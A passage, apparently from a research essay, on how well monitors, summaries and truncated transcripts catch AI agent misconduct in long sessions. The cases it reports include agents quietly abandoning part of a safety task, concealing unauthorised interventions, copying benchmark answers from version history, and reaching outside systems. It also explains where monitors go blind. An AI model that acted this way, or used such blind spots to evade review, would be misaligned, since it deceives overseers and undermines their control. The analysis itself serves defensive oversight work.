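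*TRACE* (2026), which studies safety in long sessions, distinguishes compositional, delayed and sparse evidence. The credentials are an example of delayed evidence, because their importance becomes clear only later. Its system compresses the safety evidence from a session, but the component that makes the final judgement also reads the raw transcript. A chunked monitor can do something similar by noting the step number of anything unusual and returning to the original text when a later step makes it relevant. It can't do this if a summary has been stored in place of the transcript. The monitor should also receive the user's full instructions with every chunk.

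Zhang and colleagues did not test a running summary. The closest result comes from a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, cited in Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026), of monitors that read a series of changes to a shared codebase. One monitor kept track of suspicious links between the changes. When it worked alongside others, the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection fell from 93% to 47%. Monitors that received more of the raw history instead did substantially worse. Carrying notes forward can therefore help, at least when the notes record a specific kind of connection.

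### Letting the monitor search for evidence

Other designs separate finding the relevant steps from judging them. In the extract-and-evaluate method, which *Back to Basics* (2026) builds on, one monitor reads the complete transcript and selects suspicious steps, and another scores the session from those steps alone. The second monitor reads far less text, so irrelevant steps are less likely to affect its score. But that score depends entirely on the selection. If the first monitor selected step 124 but left out step 120, the second would have the same problem as a monitor that scores a step alone.

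Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, organised the evidence without using a language model. Their software groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and keeps links to the original text. They tested this on real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only the part before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked. Seven of the eight models used as monitors scored higher with the grouped evidence than with the original text, by 0.01 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

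A monitor can also search the record itself, using tools to open the parts it chooses. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared this with one-pass reading on recordings of people doing long computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers created the bad cases by swapping the instructions within a pair, so each bad recording showed competent, complete work that did not match its instruction.

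The table gives results for four models on the 528 harder cases. Good recordings that were rejected count as false positives, and invalid answers count as errors.

| Model | Bad rejected, one pass | Good rejected, one pass | Bad rejected, with tools | Good rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.7% | 43.6% | 90.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 30.0% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 24.7% |
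| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.2% | 14.1% | 71.1% | 32.6% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 detected more bad recordings and raised fewer false alarms. The other three models also detected more bad recordings but raised more false alarms, and for Qwen the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Lù and colleagues caution that the comparison changes the whole harness, so it can't show which part made the difference. They chose the harder cases because other models had often misjudged them. On the 683 easier ones, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6% across good and bad recordings.

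The test measures whether someone completed a task as requested, and nobody in the recordings was hiding anything. Judges were worst at recognising and correctly labelling the errors most relevant to misconduct, in which the main task succeeds but something unwanted also happens. In one recording, a person finished the requested project work but posted the update to the wrong channel, one for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

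Judges also need the instruction. When Lù and colleagues withheld it from Qwen, the model labelled 98.9% of the good recordings and 98.9% of the bad ones as successful.

A monitor that searches a log may leave most of it unread. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to find the cause of known failures. On one benchmark the typical log had 100,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 initially read about 20,000. Raj and colleagues argue that judges tend to settle early on a plausible explanation, so they used three further turns to tell the judge to challenge its answer and look at evidence it had not yet examined.

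On logs with a median of 286,000 tokens, this raised Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken answers. Only asking the model to reconsider raised its score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On short logs, where the judge had already seen nearly everything, further turns often led it to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

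A company that uses such a monitor should therefore log which steps the monitor opened. Otherwise the company may count a session as covered even though the monitor never read steps 120 to 125.

### A limit on every monitor

Better reading can only use differences that exist in the record. Suppose that good sessions produce records according to one probability distribution, P, and bad sessions according to another, Q. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of records:

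d = max over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if good and bad sessions produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record can come from both.

A monitor divides all possible records into those it flags and those it doesn't. Call the flagged set F. The true-positive rate is then Q(F) and the false-positive rate is P(F). Their difference is Q(F) − P(F), which can't exceed d because d is the largest such difference for any set. A monitor that decides partly at random is an average of monitors with fixed sets, so the same limit applies to it. Hence:

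true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

In an invented example, a record can show one of three things:

| What the record shows | Good sessions | Bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No database query | 75% | 30% |
| A query from the agent's own account | 24% | 10% |
| A query from someone else's account | 1% | 60% |

Flagging only the last row works best, with a true-positive rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 1% and d = 0.59. If the logging software removes account names, the last two rows become indistinguishable and d falls to 0.45. A monitor that flags every query then catches 70% of bad sessions but also flags 25% of good ones. To bring false positives back to 1%, it would have to flag one query in 25 at random, catching only 2.8% of bad sessions. The limit set by d would allow 46%, so a monitor that must raise few false alarms can perform far below that limit.

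The limit applies to the record the monitor receives. For a step-level monitor, that record is one step, and d may be almost zero at step 124 even though it is large for the full transcript. A more capable model can't exceed the limit, but giving the monitor more evidence, such as an environment log, can raise it.

The same inequality also gives a lower bound on d from a monitor's results. In Lù and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90.0% of the bad recordings and 28.2% of the good ones, so d for those recordings was at least about 0.62. When a monitor performs poorly, it's harder to tell whether the record lacks the evidence or the monitor failed to use it.

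### How length affected monitors in *The Oversight Gap*

Xu separated these two explanations by building sessions in which d was known. A user of a shared service asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. In a bad session, the reply contains another customer's detail. In the basic version, each detail has four equally plausible values, and the user's value and the other customer's are picked at random. The reply therefore looks the same in good and bad sessions, and d is 0. All nine language models Xu tested performed at chance, the best possible result when d is 0.

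Xu then made some leaks obvious by giving a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. When every leak was of this kind (d = 1), a 20-line program that checked the type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%, where 50% is chance. For seven of the models, Xu added a sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the request, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the shortfall was therefore because the models hadn't been told what to check. The added sentence made no difference when d was 0.

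Xu also built sessions of 2 to 64 turns, in which the assistant makes tool calls, gives the detail halfway through and continues working. With d at 0, monitors that saw one session averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. The longer records contained no more evidence about the leak.

In another condition, the monitors received two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed in the second, and a rule to block the reply if the stated value differed. This gave them enough evidence to decide, and the nine models averaged 90.0% on the short exchanges of the main experiment. Xu tested seven models on the longer sessions, where they averaged 86.3% at 16 turns. Five of the seven held steady or improved as the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better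 than chance on long ones. This drop could not have been predicted from their short-session results.

The models were older, the sessions were synthetic, and 64 turns is short compared with 400 steps. Current monitors may perform better, but an operator can't assume so from tests on short transcripts. The operator could get a better test by planting known events near the beginning, middle and end of sessions as long as those the monitor will read.

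The two-run method is also hard to apply to real agents. Their outputs vary even when nothing is wrong, so a difference between two runs may not indicate a problem. Xu shows that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference to be detected, so halving ε requires about four times as many runs. Yet some questions require comparing runs, such as whether an agent behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. One complete transcript shows what the agent did under one set of conditions, and even a perfect reader may be unable to tell from it what the agent would have done under others.

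## What a summary keeps and what it loses

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read the transcript of the 400-step session and two minutes to read a one-page summary. People who delegate long tasks to agents therefore tend to check scores, test results and summaries, as the yage.ai commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* observes. This works as long as someone can go back to the transcript. If the company has kept only a summary, and it omits the database query at step 124, nobody may ever learn of the query.

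### Who writes the summary and why

The word "summary" covers several quite different texts.

| Kind | Writer | Purpose | What it might contain for the 400-step session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent | To tell the user the result | The repair is finished and the tests pass |
| Compaction text | Usually the agent's own model | To let the work continue | Whatever the rest of the repair needs |
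| Independent summary | A separate model | To inform a reviewer | Whatever its instructions ask for |
| Reasoning summary | A model run by the provider | To give customers the gist of hidden reasoning | A paraphrase of why the agent opened the credentials |
| Metadata and labels | Ordinary software or a classifier | To make sessions easy to count and search | "Shell command, 2.1 seconds" or "low risk" |

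An investigator should treat most of a summary as claims rather than direct evidence. When an agent runs a query, the transcript is evidence of it because the harness copied the query there when it ran the command. The value of a summary's description depends on whether its writer noticed the query, thought it worth mentioning and described it correctly. Raw metadata, such as the duration of a command, is also direct evidence. A label such as "low risk" is a classifier's estimate, even though it may sit beside the metadata in the log and look just as factual.

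If an agent reports its own breach, the company has good reason to investigate. A report that mentions no breach is worth much less, since agents sometimes hide what they have done. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one simulated research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. Anthropic advises caution with such rates because it was deliberately searching for failures.

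Each text also shows what its reader was given. If the agent's final report claimed it had stayed inside the project, the report would prove that the agent made a false statement. The compaction text shows what the model had to work from after step 200. If that text left out the instruction to stay inside one project, a breach at step 300 would look more like a software fault than a decision to ignore the user.

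A compaction text is meant to help the agent finish the task. *computer use best practices*, a set of notes for developers, recommends that it include the user's instructions word for word, the constraints, the actions taken, errors and fixes, progress, the current state and the next step. The query could appear under "actions taken", but the list has no heading for rules the agent may have broken. The agent also has little reason to keep details it no longer needs. In the main version of the example, it has deleted its copy of the credentials and finished with the database. In variant B, the credentials are still in a configuration file, so a description of the current state might well include them.

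A reasoning summary gives the customer a second model's shortened version of an account that may itself be unfaithful. The lost detail matters most when an investigator must tell a deliberate breach from a mistake. Suppose the agent reasoned, "These belong to a colleague, but my own access has failed." The customer might receive only "considers ways to reach the database". The provider may still have the original wording, so the customer should ask for it before the retention period ends.

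### Why a summary cannot improve on the record

An independent summary deserves more trust than the agent's own report, but a mathematical limit still applies to it.

1. The summariser receives the record of a session and nothing else. It may make some random choices, but these do not depend on whether the session was good or bad.
2. Anything a monitor can do with the summary, another monitor could do with the record, by running the same summariser first and then applying the same rule.
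3. Any combination of true-positive and false-positive rates that is possible with summaries is therefore possible with records.
4. So the best possible monitor of summaries cannot do better than the best possible monitor of records.

In the notation used earlier for the limit on every monitor, let g(R) be the summary of record R, let F be the set of summaries that the monitor flags, and let A be the set of records whose summaries fall in F. Then

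Q(g(R) in F) − P(g(R) in F) = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ d

Summarising session records can therefore reduce the total variation distance between good and bad sessions, but can't increase it. This result is an example of a data-processing inequality.

Summarizing a session doesn't have to shrink the distance. In the earlier three-row example, a summary that records only whether the agent used someone else's account, yes or no, keeps d at 0.59. A longer summary that mentions "a database query" but not the account lowers d to 0.45, just as removing the account names did. How much of the distance a summary preserves depends on whether it includes the details that separate good sessions from bad ones, and a long, fluent summary can leave them out.

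The first premise sometimes fails. A summariser that also receives the database's log, or the user's other sessions, has more information than one session's transcript contains. The agent's own texts may be another exception. If the agent has access to reasoning that the company doesn't receive, its final report could include something missing from the company's transcript.

The second premise is about what the best possible monitor could do. Real monitors fall well short of that, especially on long transcripts, so a summary can help them in practice.

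### When a monitor does better on a summary

Suppose a general summary mentions the five bad steps, 120 to 124, with probability 0.3, and a monitor flags 80% of the events that summaries mention. The monitor then catches 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of such sessions. A better monitor would help very little, because even a perfect one would catch only the 30% of bad sessions whose summaries mention the misconduct.

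Summarising a summary loses more information. If each of two layers preserves the event with probability 0.7, the event survives both 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and the monitor catches it 39% of the time. With a third such layer, the event survives 34% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If both layers use the same criteria for importance, the second will tend to keep whatever the first kept, and survival could be close to 70%. Survival could also be lower than 49% if the first layer describes the event so blandly that the second tends to omit it. A company can end up with two layers by accident. In the example, the harness compacts the conversation at step 200, so a summariser that receives only the agent's working context at step 400 gets the first half already summarised.

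Whether 24% is a poor result depends on how well the monitor would have done with the whole transcript. All the figures in this table are invented, and the comparison assumes the same false-positive rate in every row.

| What the monitor reads | Chance that the text includes the event | Chance that the monitor then flags it | Sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, monitor poor at long texts | 100% | 15% | 15% |
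| General summary | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Summary of summaries | 49% | 80% | 39% |
| Full transcript, monitor good at long texts | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Summary by a model told to report any use of other people's credentials | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The first monitor does better with the general summary than with the transcript, but the stronger monitor does worse. A summary would have to mention the event 75% of the time to match the stronger monitor's 60% with the transcript.

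A summariser that reads all 2 million tokens at once faces the same difficulty as the monitor and is likely to miss the same things. A summary is more likely to help if the summariser works through the session a step or two at a time, so that no model has to find five steps in a very long text. Notes that a chunked monitor carries from one part to the next can serve the same purpose. Both methods still require paying to read the whole session once, which was $6 at the earlier illustrative price.

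Summarisers also report things that didn't happen. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad, and one in 500 summaries of the good sessions reports an unauthorised database query that was never made. The monitor would flag 24 bad sessions and about 160 good ones. A reviewer with the transcripts can dismiss each false alarm by looking at the relevant steps, but a reviewer with only the summaries can't tell which of the roughly 184 flags are correct.

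### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, which customers could misuse for spam or fraud. A request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page, or it might be one of thousands of fraudulent clicks on an advertisement, and Anthropic could not tell which from an individual transcript. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described how the company tried to tell these apart using layered summaries.

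A model first summarises each interaction, which is one prompt and its response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and has a fixed structure covering the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the languages used. In the second stage, a model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that describes the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns one of several harm tiers, defined with examples in its instructions, and the tier determines what people review.

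A reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The citations make false accusations fairly easy to catch, but they help less with omissions, because a reviewer who sees nothing suspicious in the report has no reason to read the original interactions.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the first stage by comparing summaries with the original text, using both real traffic and the company's own simulated attacks. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The summariser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so a current one would probably do at least as well.

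The 98% figure is weaker evidence about rare misconduct than it seems. If one interaction in 50 contained something harmful and the summariser left it out every time, 98% of the summaries would still be complete. The real sample was a better test than this because it included simulated attacks, but Sumers and colleagues do not report results for the harmful interactions separately. To estimate the value given as 0.3 in the earlier calculation, an operator has to take sessions with known misconduct and count how many summaries mention it. Choosing sessions at random would hardly help, since 300 random sessions would probably contain no bad ones if one in 1,000 is bad. If the summaries mentioned 35 of 50 planted events, the operator could be fairly confident that the true rate of mention is between about 56% and 81%.

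The second stage is harder to assess. Sumers and colleagues call the user-level reports highly reliable indicators of patterns of use. They compared the harm classifications with the reviewers' judgements but give no figures. The reviewers had also started from the same reports, so if a report left out a user's misconduct, the reviewer might have missed it too, and the omission would then not have counted as an error.

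In use, the system found both attempted and actual misuse. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research, to be used alongside ordinary classifiers. They apply the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a summary of someone's intentions can be as private as the conversation itself.

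Hierarchical summarisation complemented Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Clio summarises and clusters interactions across many users to reveal broad patterns, while hierarchical summarisation examines individual users' behaviour in depth. Both were designed to study what people do with Claude. Applying the same design to an agent's own conduct would normally require grouping sessions by agent or task. The summariser would also need the agent's instructions and permissions, because an agent's misconduct often means exceeding them.

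### Two lines for every action

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses much shorter summaries to help people find misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. The software divides transcripts into actions. For each action, a language model writes one line of about ten words on what the agent did and another on why it probably did it. The model must describe failed actions as failures and leave out file names, library names and other project-specific details. Two agents that search for a function in different programs should therefore get almost identical summaries.

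A second model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and the software uses these to place every action on a two-dimensional map. Similar actions end up close together. The software then compares groups of sessions, such as those of different models on the same test. At each point p on the map it calculates

density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

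A high value means that group g takes the actions in that area much more often than the other groups do. A person looks at these areas first and clicks on a point to read the original action. The software doesn't decide whether anything is wrong.

In this way, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell. MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%.

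Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to look at before reaching the first clear case of misconduct. They repeated the measurement with the original text of each action on the map in place of its summary. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In the third test, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 could find the solutions in the version history.

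| Test | Share of actions that were clear misconduct | Actions read, with summaries | Actions read, without summaries | Actions read, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder-V1 | 3.3% | 3 | 31 | 29 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. The summaries helped in every test. Without them, the map in the third test was no better than random order. This is consistent with the data-processing argument, because the original text contained everything the summaries did. But the software could not pick out the agent's behaviour among all the names and code. The summaries left that material out, which made the behaviour easier to compare.

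Processing 11,855 actions, averaging 11,000 characters each, cost about $35. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the summariser and the model that places actions on the map with two older models from 2024, a person still reached the first clear case within two to four actions on average.

The method would probably not find steps 120 to 124 of the example session. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour found in only a few sessions may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison is less useful when every group misbehaves equally often. If one session in 1,000 resembles the example, the five bad steps are among 400,000 actions, whereas at least one action in 100 was misconduct in the tests.

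The summary of step 120 would also leave out the detail that makes the step improper, the file path, because the summariser has to omit it. The software might produce "Read a credentials file / For obtaining database access", and an agent that opened its own project's credentials would get the same two lines. The second line could even make a breach seem reasonable, because it gives a plausible motive that the summariser only guessed. A person who opens the original can correct both problems. Hodoscope's summaries work well as an index to the transcripts, but the index would lose most of its value if a company deleted the transcripts.

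### Telling the summariser what to look for

A summariser can describe an improper action as routine. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's search of a project's version history for the solution to its task. The model called this "a routine investigation step". When they explained that some agents had used the history to copy solutions, it recognised the problem immediately. This was a single example, and the model was judging the action rather than summarising it, but a summariser that made the same mistake would probably leave out the search.

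In the 400-step session, telling the summariser to "report any use of credentials that the user did not provide" might raise the chance that the summary mentions the query from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the last row of the earlier table. With the same monitor, detection would rise from 24% to 72%. The instruction has to cover the relevant behaviour. A summariser told to concentrate on deleted files might describe step 125 in detail as the removal of a temporary file and leave out the query.

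Anthropic's system gives the summariser a list of harms and also tells it to report clearly harmful use that is not on the list. Sumers and colleagues say that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which their specification had not explicitly covered. The result is useful, but almost any model would recognise such attempts as dangerous. Reading the version history, by contrast, looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how an agent can exploit it.

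Adding examples of misconduct to a model's instructions can help it recognise less obvious cases, but can also narrow its attention. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of monitors that read full transcripts from ImpossibleBench. At a false-positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's true-positive rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the stronger model already understood these patterns and that the examples may have anchored it to them. They tested only one set of examples, so it is unclear how general the effect is. An operator should compare the old and new instructions on known cases before relying on either.

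### When the definition of misconduct changes

A company bases its instructions to a summariser on what it is worried about at the time, and that can change after the session has ended. Suppose the company stores only the yes-or-no answer to whether an agent used someone else's account. A month later, it learns that the database contained medical records and that no agent should have queried it at all. In the three-row example, 99% of good sessions have the answer "no", and about a quarter of those include a query from the agent's own account. The company can't tell which ones, so the summary is almost useless for finding out which agents queried the database, even though it preserved everything needed to answer the original question.

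An organisation that kept the full transcripts could write new instructions and summarise every session again. This would mean reading the stored text again, but none of the original evidence would be missing.

Anthropic had to go back through old sessions after it discovered that some of its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, including public IP addresses and web addresses. A program can find such strings in the original text with little computation. Many of them would have been lost in a summary like those in Hodoscope, where "connected to a server" could mean either a machine inside the test or a real company's website.

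A stored label is even less adaptable than a summary. Anthropic got no biological-weapons alerts from its contractors' platforms for eleven months because a configuration flag had turned off both a classifier and its log, but the company still had the text of the exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review all of the roughly 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197. If the company had kept only the alerts, its file for those months would have been empty, and a reader could have concluded that nothing had happened.

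After some changes in what counts as misconduct, a summary of an agent's actions remains more useful than a verdict on its behavior. Before anyone regarded reading the version history as cheating, a summary might have described it as "Inspected past versions of the code / For understanding a recent change". The purpose given in the second line would have been wrong, but a later search could still have found the session from the first line. A company that can't keep full transcripts would therefore do better to store short descriptions of every action than a paragraph on whether the agent behaved well. It would help to add the exact accounts, addresses and file paths in separate fields, or codes for them where the originals are too sensitive to keep.

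### The shared notebook

An omission is particularly hard to see in a summary, and the case of the Claude agents with a shared notebook involves one. thezvi places the case in section 5.2.2 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The agents' task was to find new kinds of training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers did not intend. They submitted datasets to an automated scoring program. The researchers rarely spoke to the agents and followed their progress through the scores, the datasets and summaries, according to the yage.ai commentary.

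The agent that first decided to stop looking for new techniques explained in its reasoning that the work amounted to making data better at evading safety monitors, though it accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting. Nothing in the scores showed that other agents had followed its note. Someone opened the notebook after three days only because progress was slower than expected.

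The scores could not have revealed the change unless they measured novelty. Both a refined old technique and a new one can earn a good score, so agents that had abandoned half of their instructions could get the same scores as agents that were following them. The yage.ai commentary doesn't describe the contents of the summaries, but even an accurate summary could have left out the problem, because "improved the best existing technique and submitted three datasets" would be true and would sound like progress.

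A summariser that only describes events will often leave out what agents did not do. To report that agents had stopped looking for new techniques, it would need the original assignment and an instruction to list the parts that nobody had attempted. It would also need to see several agents' sessions together, since one agent that spends a day on refinement could be following a reasonable plan. None of this was necessary here because the first agent had written its decision in the notebook.

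Anthropic classifies the behaviour as a partial refusal of safety work. thezvi is more sympathetic to the agents because their task could do harm outside the experiment. He agrees that quietly doing less than the task required could become dangerous, but he suspects a fault in the process, and perhaps a lack of trust, more than in the model's aims. He thinks an agent that won't do a task should be free to refuse openly. An open refusal would also have been much easier for a summariser to report.

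The yage.ai commentary recommends deciding before a task begins which actions must occur, then having software check that they did. It also advises reviewers to choose original outputs at random rather than rely on those the model has highlighted. Each check would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the change sooner if someone had specified what a new technique would look like. The checks would have mattered even more if the agents had not recorded their reasons in the notebook, because the researchers would then have had to notice from the datasets alone that new techniques had stopped appearing.

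## What the last part of a session can reveal about earlier steps

Suppose a company keeps the last 40 steps of each session word for word and deletes the rest. From the 400-step session, it would keep steps 361 to 400, in which the agent finishes the repair, runs the tests and writes its report. This *last segment* is a tenth of the transcript and, unlike a summary, is direct evidence of the steps it covers. But the agent queried the database at step 124, so the company would have deleted the query and the next 236 steps.

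A reader can learn of the query only if something kept a trace of it across that gap. Files and databases in the environment can do this because they keep a change until someone reverses it. The agent's working context, which is the text the harness sends to the model at each step, can also keep a trace. The model itself keeps none, since running a model does not change it.

### Four routes

The act may have left a lasting change in the environment. In variant B, the credentials are still in the configuration file, where anyone who opens the project can find them. A reader who has only the last segment will see them only if a late step happens to display them, for instance if the agent lists its changes before writing its report. There is no such evidence when the act changed nothing or someone has reversed the change, and it can go unnoticed when nobody looks in the right place. Even when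 found, it may not show who was responsible, since a developer could have put the credentials in the file a year earlier.

A later step may mention the act or rely on it. If the agent had copied ten customer records from the database into its test data, the tests in the last segment would use those records, and a careful reader might ask where they came from. The reader can't detect the act this way if the remaining work doesn't need it or uses its result without naming the source. A value with no visible source stands out in a full transcript, but almost everything in the last segment lacks one because the first 360 steps are missing.

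Earlier text may still be in the agent's context. In the example, the request that the harness sends at step 361 contains the summary written at step 200 and the full text of steps 201 to 360. If the company saves that whole request, it will have a word-for-word record of misconduct at step 220, but it will have a record of the query at step 124 only if the summary mentions it. This method fails when compaction or trimming has removed the text, or when the harness carries it forward in a form that people can't read, as Codex does. Saving the whole final request would take about 4 MB, compared with 0.8 MB for the last 40 steps alone, so the improvement requires little extra storage.

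The agent may also admit the act when someone asks, but only if it still has the information, recognises the act as improper and chooses to disclose it. If the summary at step 200 left out the query, the agent would probably answer no when asked at step 401 whether it had used anyone else's credentials, and nothing in its context would contradict that answer. Someone also has to ask before the harness discards the context, because a new session with the same model has no information about the old one.

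| Route | Main version | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect | Nothing in the project, because the query only read data and the agent deleted its copy of the credentials | The credentials, if someone opens the file or a late step displays it |
| Later mention or reliance | None, because the rest of the repair needs neither the credentials nor the data | Possible, if the program reads the file when the tests run |
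| Earlier text in context | Only if the summary at step 200 mentions the query | Somewhat more likely, because a summary of the current state may list the file |
| Admission | Only if the summary mentions the query and the agent then discloses it | Somewhat more likely, because the agent can open the file again |

In the main version, someone who reads only the last segment will most likely learn nothing. The database's log may still contain the query, under the colleague's name, but the reader has no reason to look for it. In variant B, the reader has a fair chance of discovering that something is wrong, but not which tables the agent queried.

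A company that keeps only the last segment of each session should inspect the environment and question the agent before the session closes, because both can add evidence, which cutting or summarising a transcript can't do.

### Data that the agent read but never changed

An agent that only reads data leaves its environment unchanged. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the answers to their challenges in online blogs. The final answer is then correct, and the agent's machine may look the same as it would after an honest solution.

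In *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to choose one of three programs that claimed to do the same job, such as removing personal details from a document. All three returned identical output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden. In one study, every output was correct, but agents had run the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials in which it was listed first, and in none of the trials in which it was listed lower.

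They also prove that a judge who has only the request, the input and the output cannot tell the two kinds of run apart better than chance. This is the d = 0 case of the earlier limit on every monitor.

The forbidden effects differed between tasks. When unpacking an archive, the counterfeit wrote a file outside the target folder, which an inspection of the disk would reveal. When converting a table, it read an unrelated file, which a reader could discover only from the step itself or a log of file reads.

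### An act that the agent later undid

Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights at step 130, uses them, and removes them at step 140. The system's settings will be the same before and after the session. The system may still keep indirect traces, such as a changed modification date or a gap in a series of record numbers, but a reader has to know to look for them.

A change can have effects that remain after the agent reverses it. If the agent copied data elsewhere while it had the extra rights, the copy still exists. The reversal is also ambiguous, like the deletion at step 125, so a reader who finds it can't infer much from it.

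Regular snapshots of the environment can miss short-lived changes. If a company takes a snapshot every *s* steps, and a change lasting *L* steps begins at a random point between snapshots, the chance that at least one snapshot includes it is *L*/*s*, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's temporary copy of the credentials existed for about five steps, so snapshots every 50 steps would have about a 10% chance of including it.

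### An act by a subagent that has ended

If the main agent had delegated the database work to a subagent, the main agent's transcript would contain only the subagent's final response, perhaps "the connection settings are correct". Even that response would come too early in the transcript to appear in the last segment.

Questioning the main agent would not help much, since it never had the details, and the subagent can't be questioned because its context no longer exists. The only remaining evidence is any lasting effect of the subagent's actions, which is how people at Anthropic discovered the unlogged subagents on the computing cluster. If those subagents had only read files, they would have left no such evidence.

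A company can reduce this problem by keeping the last 40 steps of every transcript, including each subagent's, rather than the last 40 steps of the session. It would then have a complete record of any subagent that took 40 steps or fewer. If a subagent took several hundred steps, the company would have the same problem as with the main agent.

### Why a clean ending is weak evidence

A session has a clean ending if its last segment contains nothing suspicious. In this invented example, one session in 1,000 is bad, and 98% of good sessions and 70% of bad ones have clean endings. In that 70%, the misconduct came early and left no trace that the reader noticed.

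Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad, and 70 of those end cleanly. So do 97,902 of the 99,900 good ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | clean ending) = 70 / (70 + 97,902) = 0.07%

or about one in 1,400. Reading the ending has moved the estimate only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,400, and a company that cleared every session with a clean ending would clear 70 of its 100 bad ones.

A suspicious ending is much more informative. It appears in 30 bad sessions and 1,998 good ones, so about one in 68 sessions with a suspicious ending is bad. That is roughly 15 times the original rate, and probably enough to justify a closer look. Last segments are therefore more useful for choosing sessions to investigate than for clearing them.

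How strongly a clean ending suggests that a session was good depends mainly on how many bad sessions also end cleanly. The inputs to this table are also invented, though the results are calculated from them, and as before, 98% of good sessions end cleanly. The right-hand column might describe sessions that someone already has reason to suspect.

| Bad sessions that end cleanly | Chance that a session with a clean ending is bad, if 1 in 1,000 sessions is bad | The same chance, if 1 in 20 sessions is bad |
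|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,030 | 1 in 21 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 28 |
| 30% | 1 in 3,260 | 1 in 63 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 370 |

A clean ending is strong evidence that no misconduct happened earlier only in the last row. That row might be realistic for misconduct that disrupts the rest of the session, such as deleting a database that later steps need, but it is unlikely to be realistic for a query that doesn't affect later steps.

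A company can make matters worse by rewarding clean endings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build on a result about evaluators who see only part of what an agent did. Let J be the true value of an agent's conduct, J_obs the value that an evaluator assigns from the visible part, and Δ = J_obs − J the evaluator's error. Suppose agent A is truly better, but the evaluator prefers agent B. Then:

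1. J_obs(B) ≥ J_obs(A), because the evaluator prefers B.
2. J(B) + Δ(B) ≥ J(A) + Δ(A), by the definition of the error.
3. Δ(B) − Δ(A) ≥ J(A) − J(B), after rearranging.

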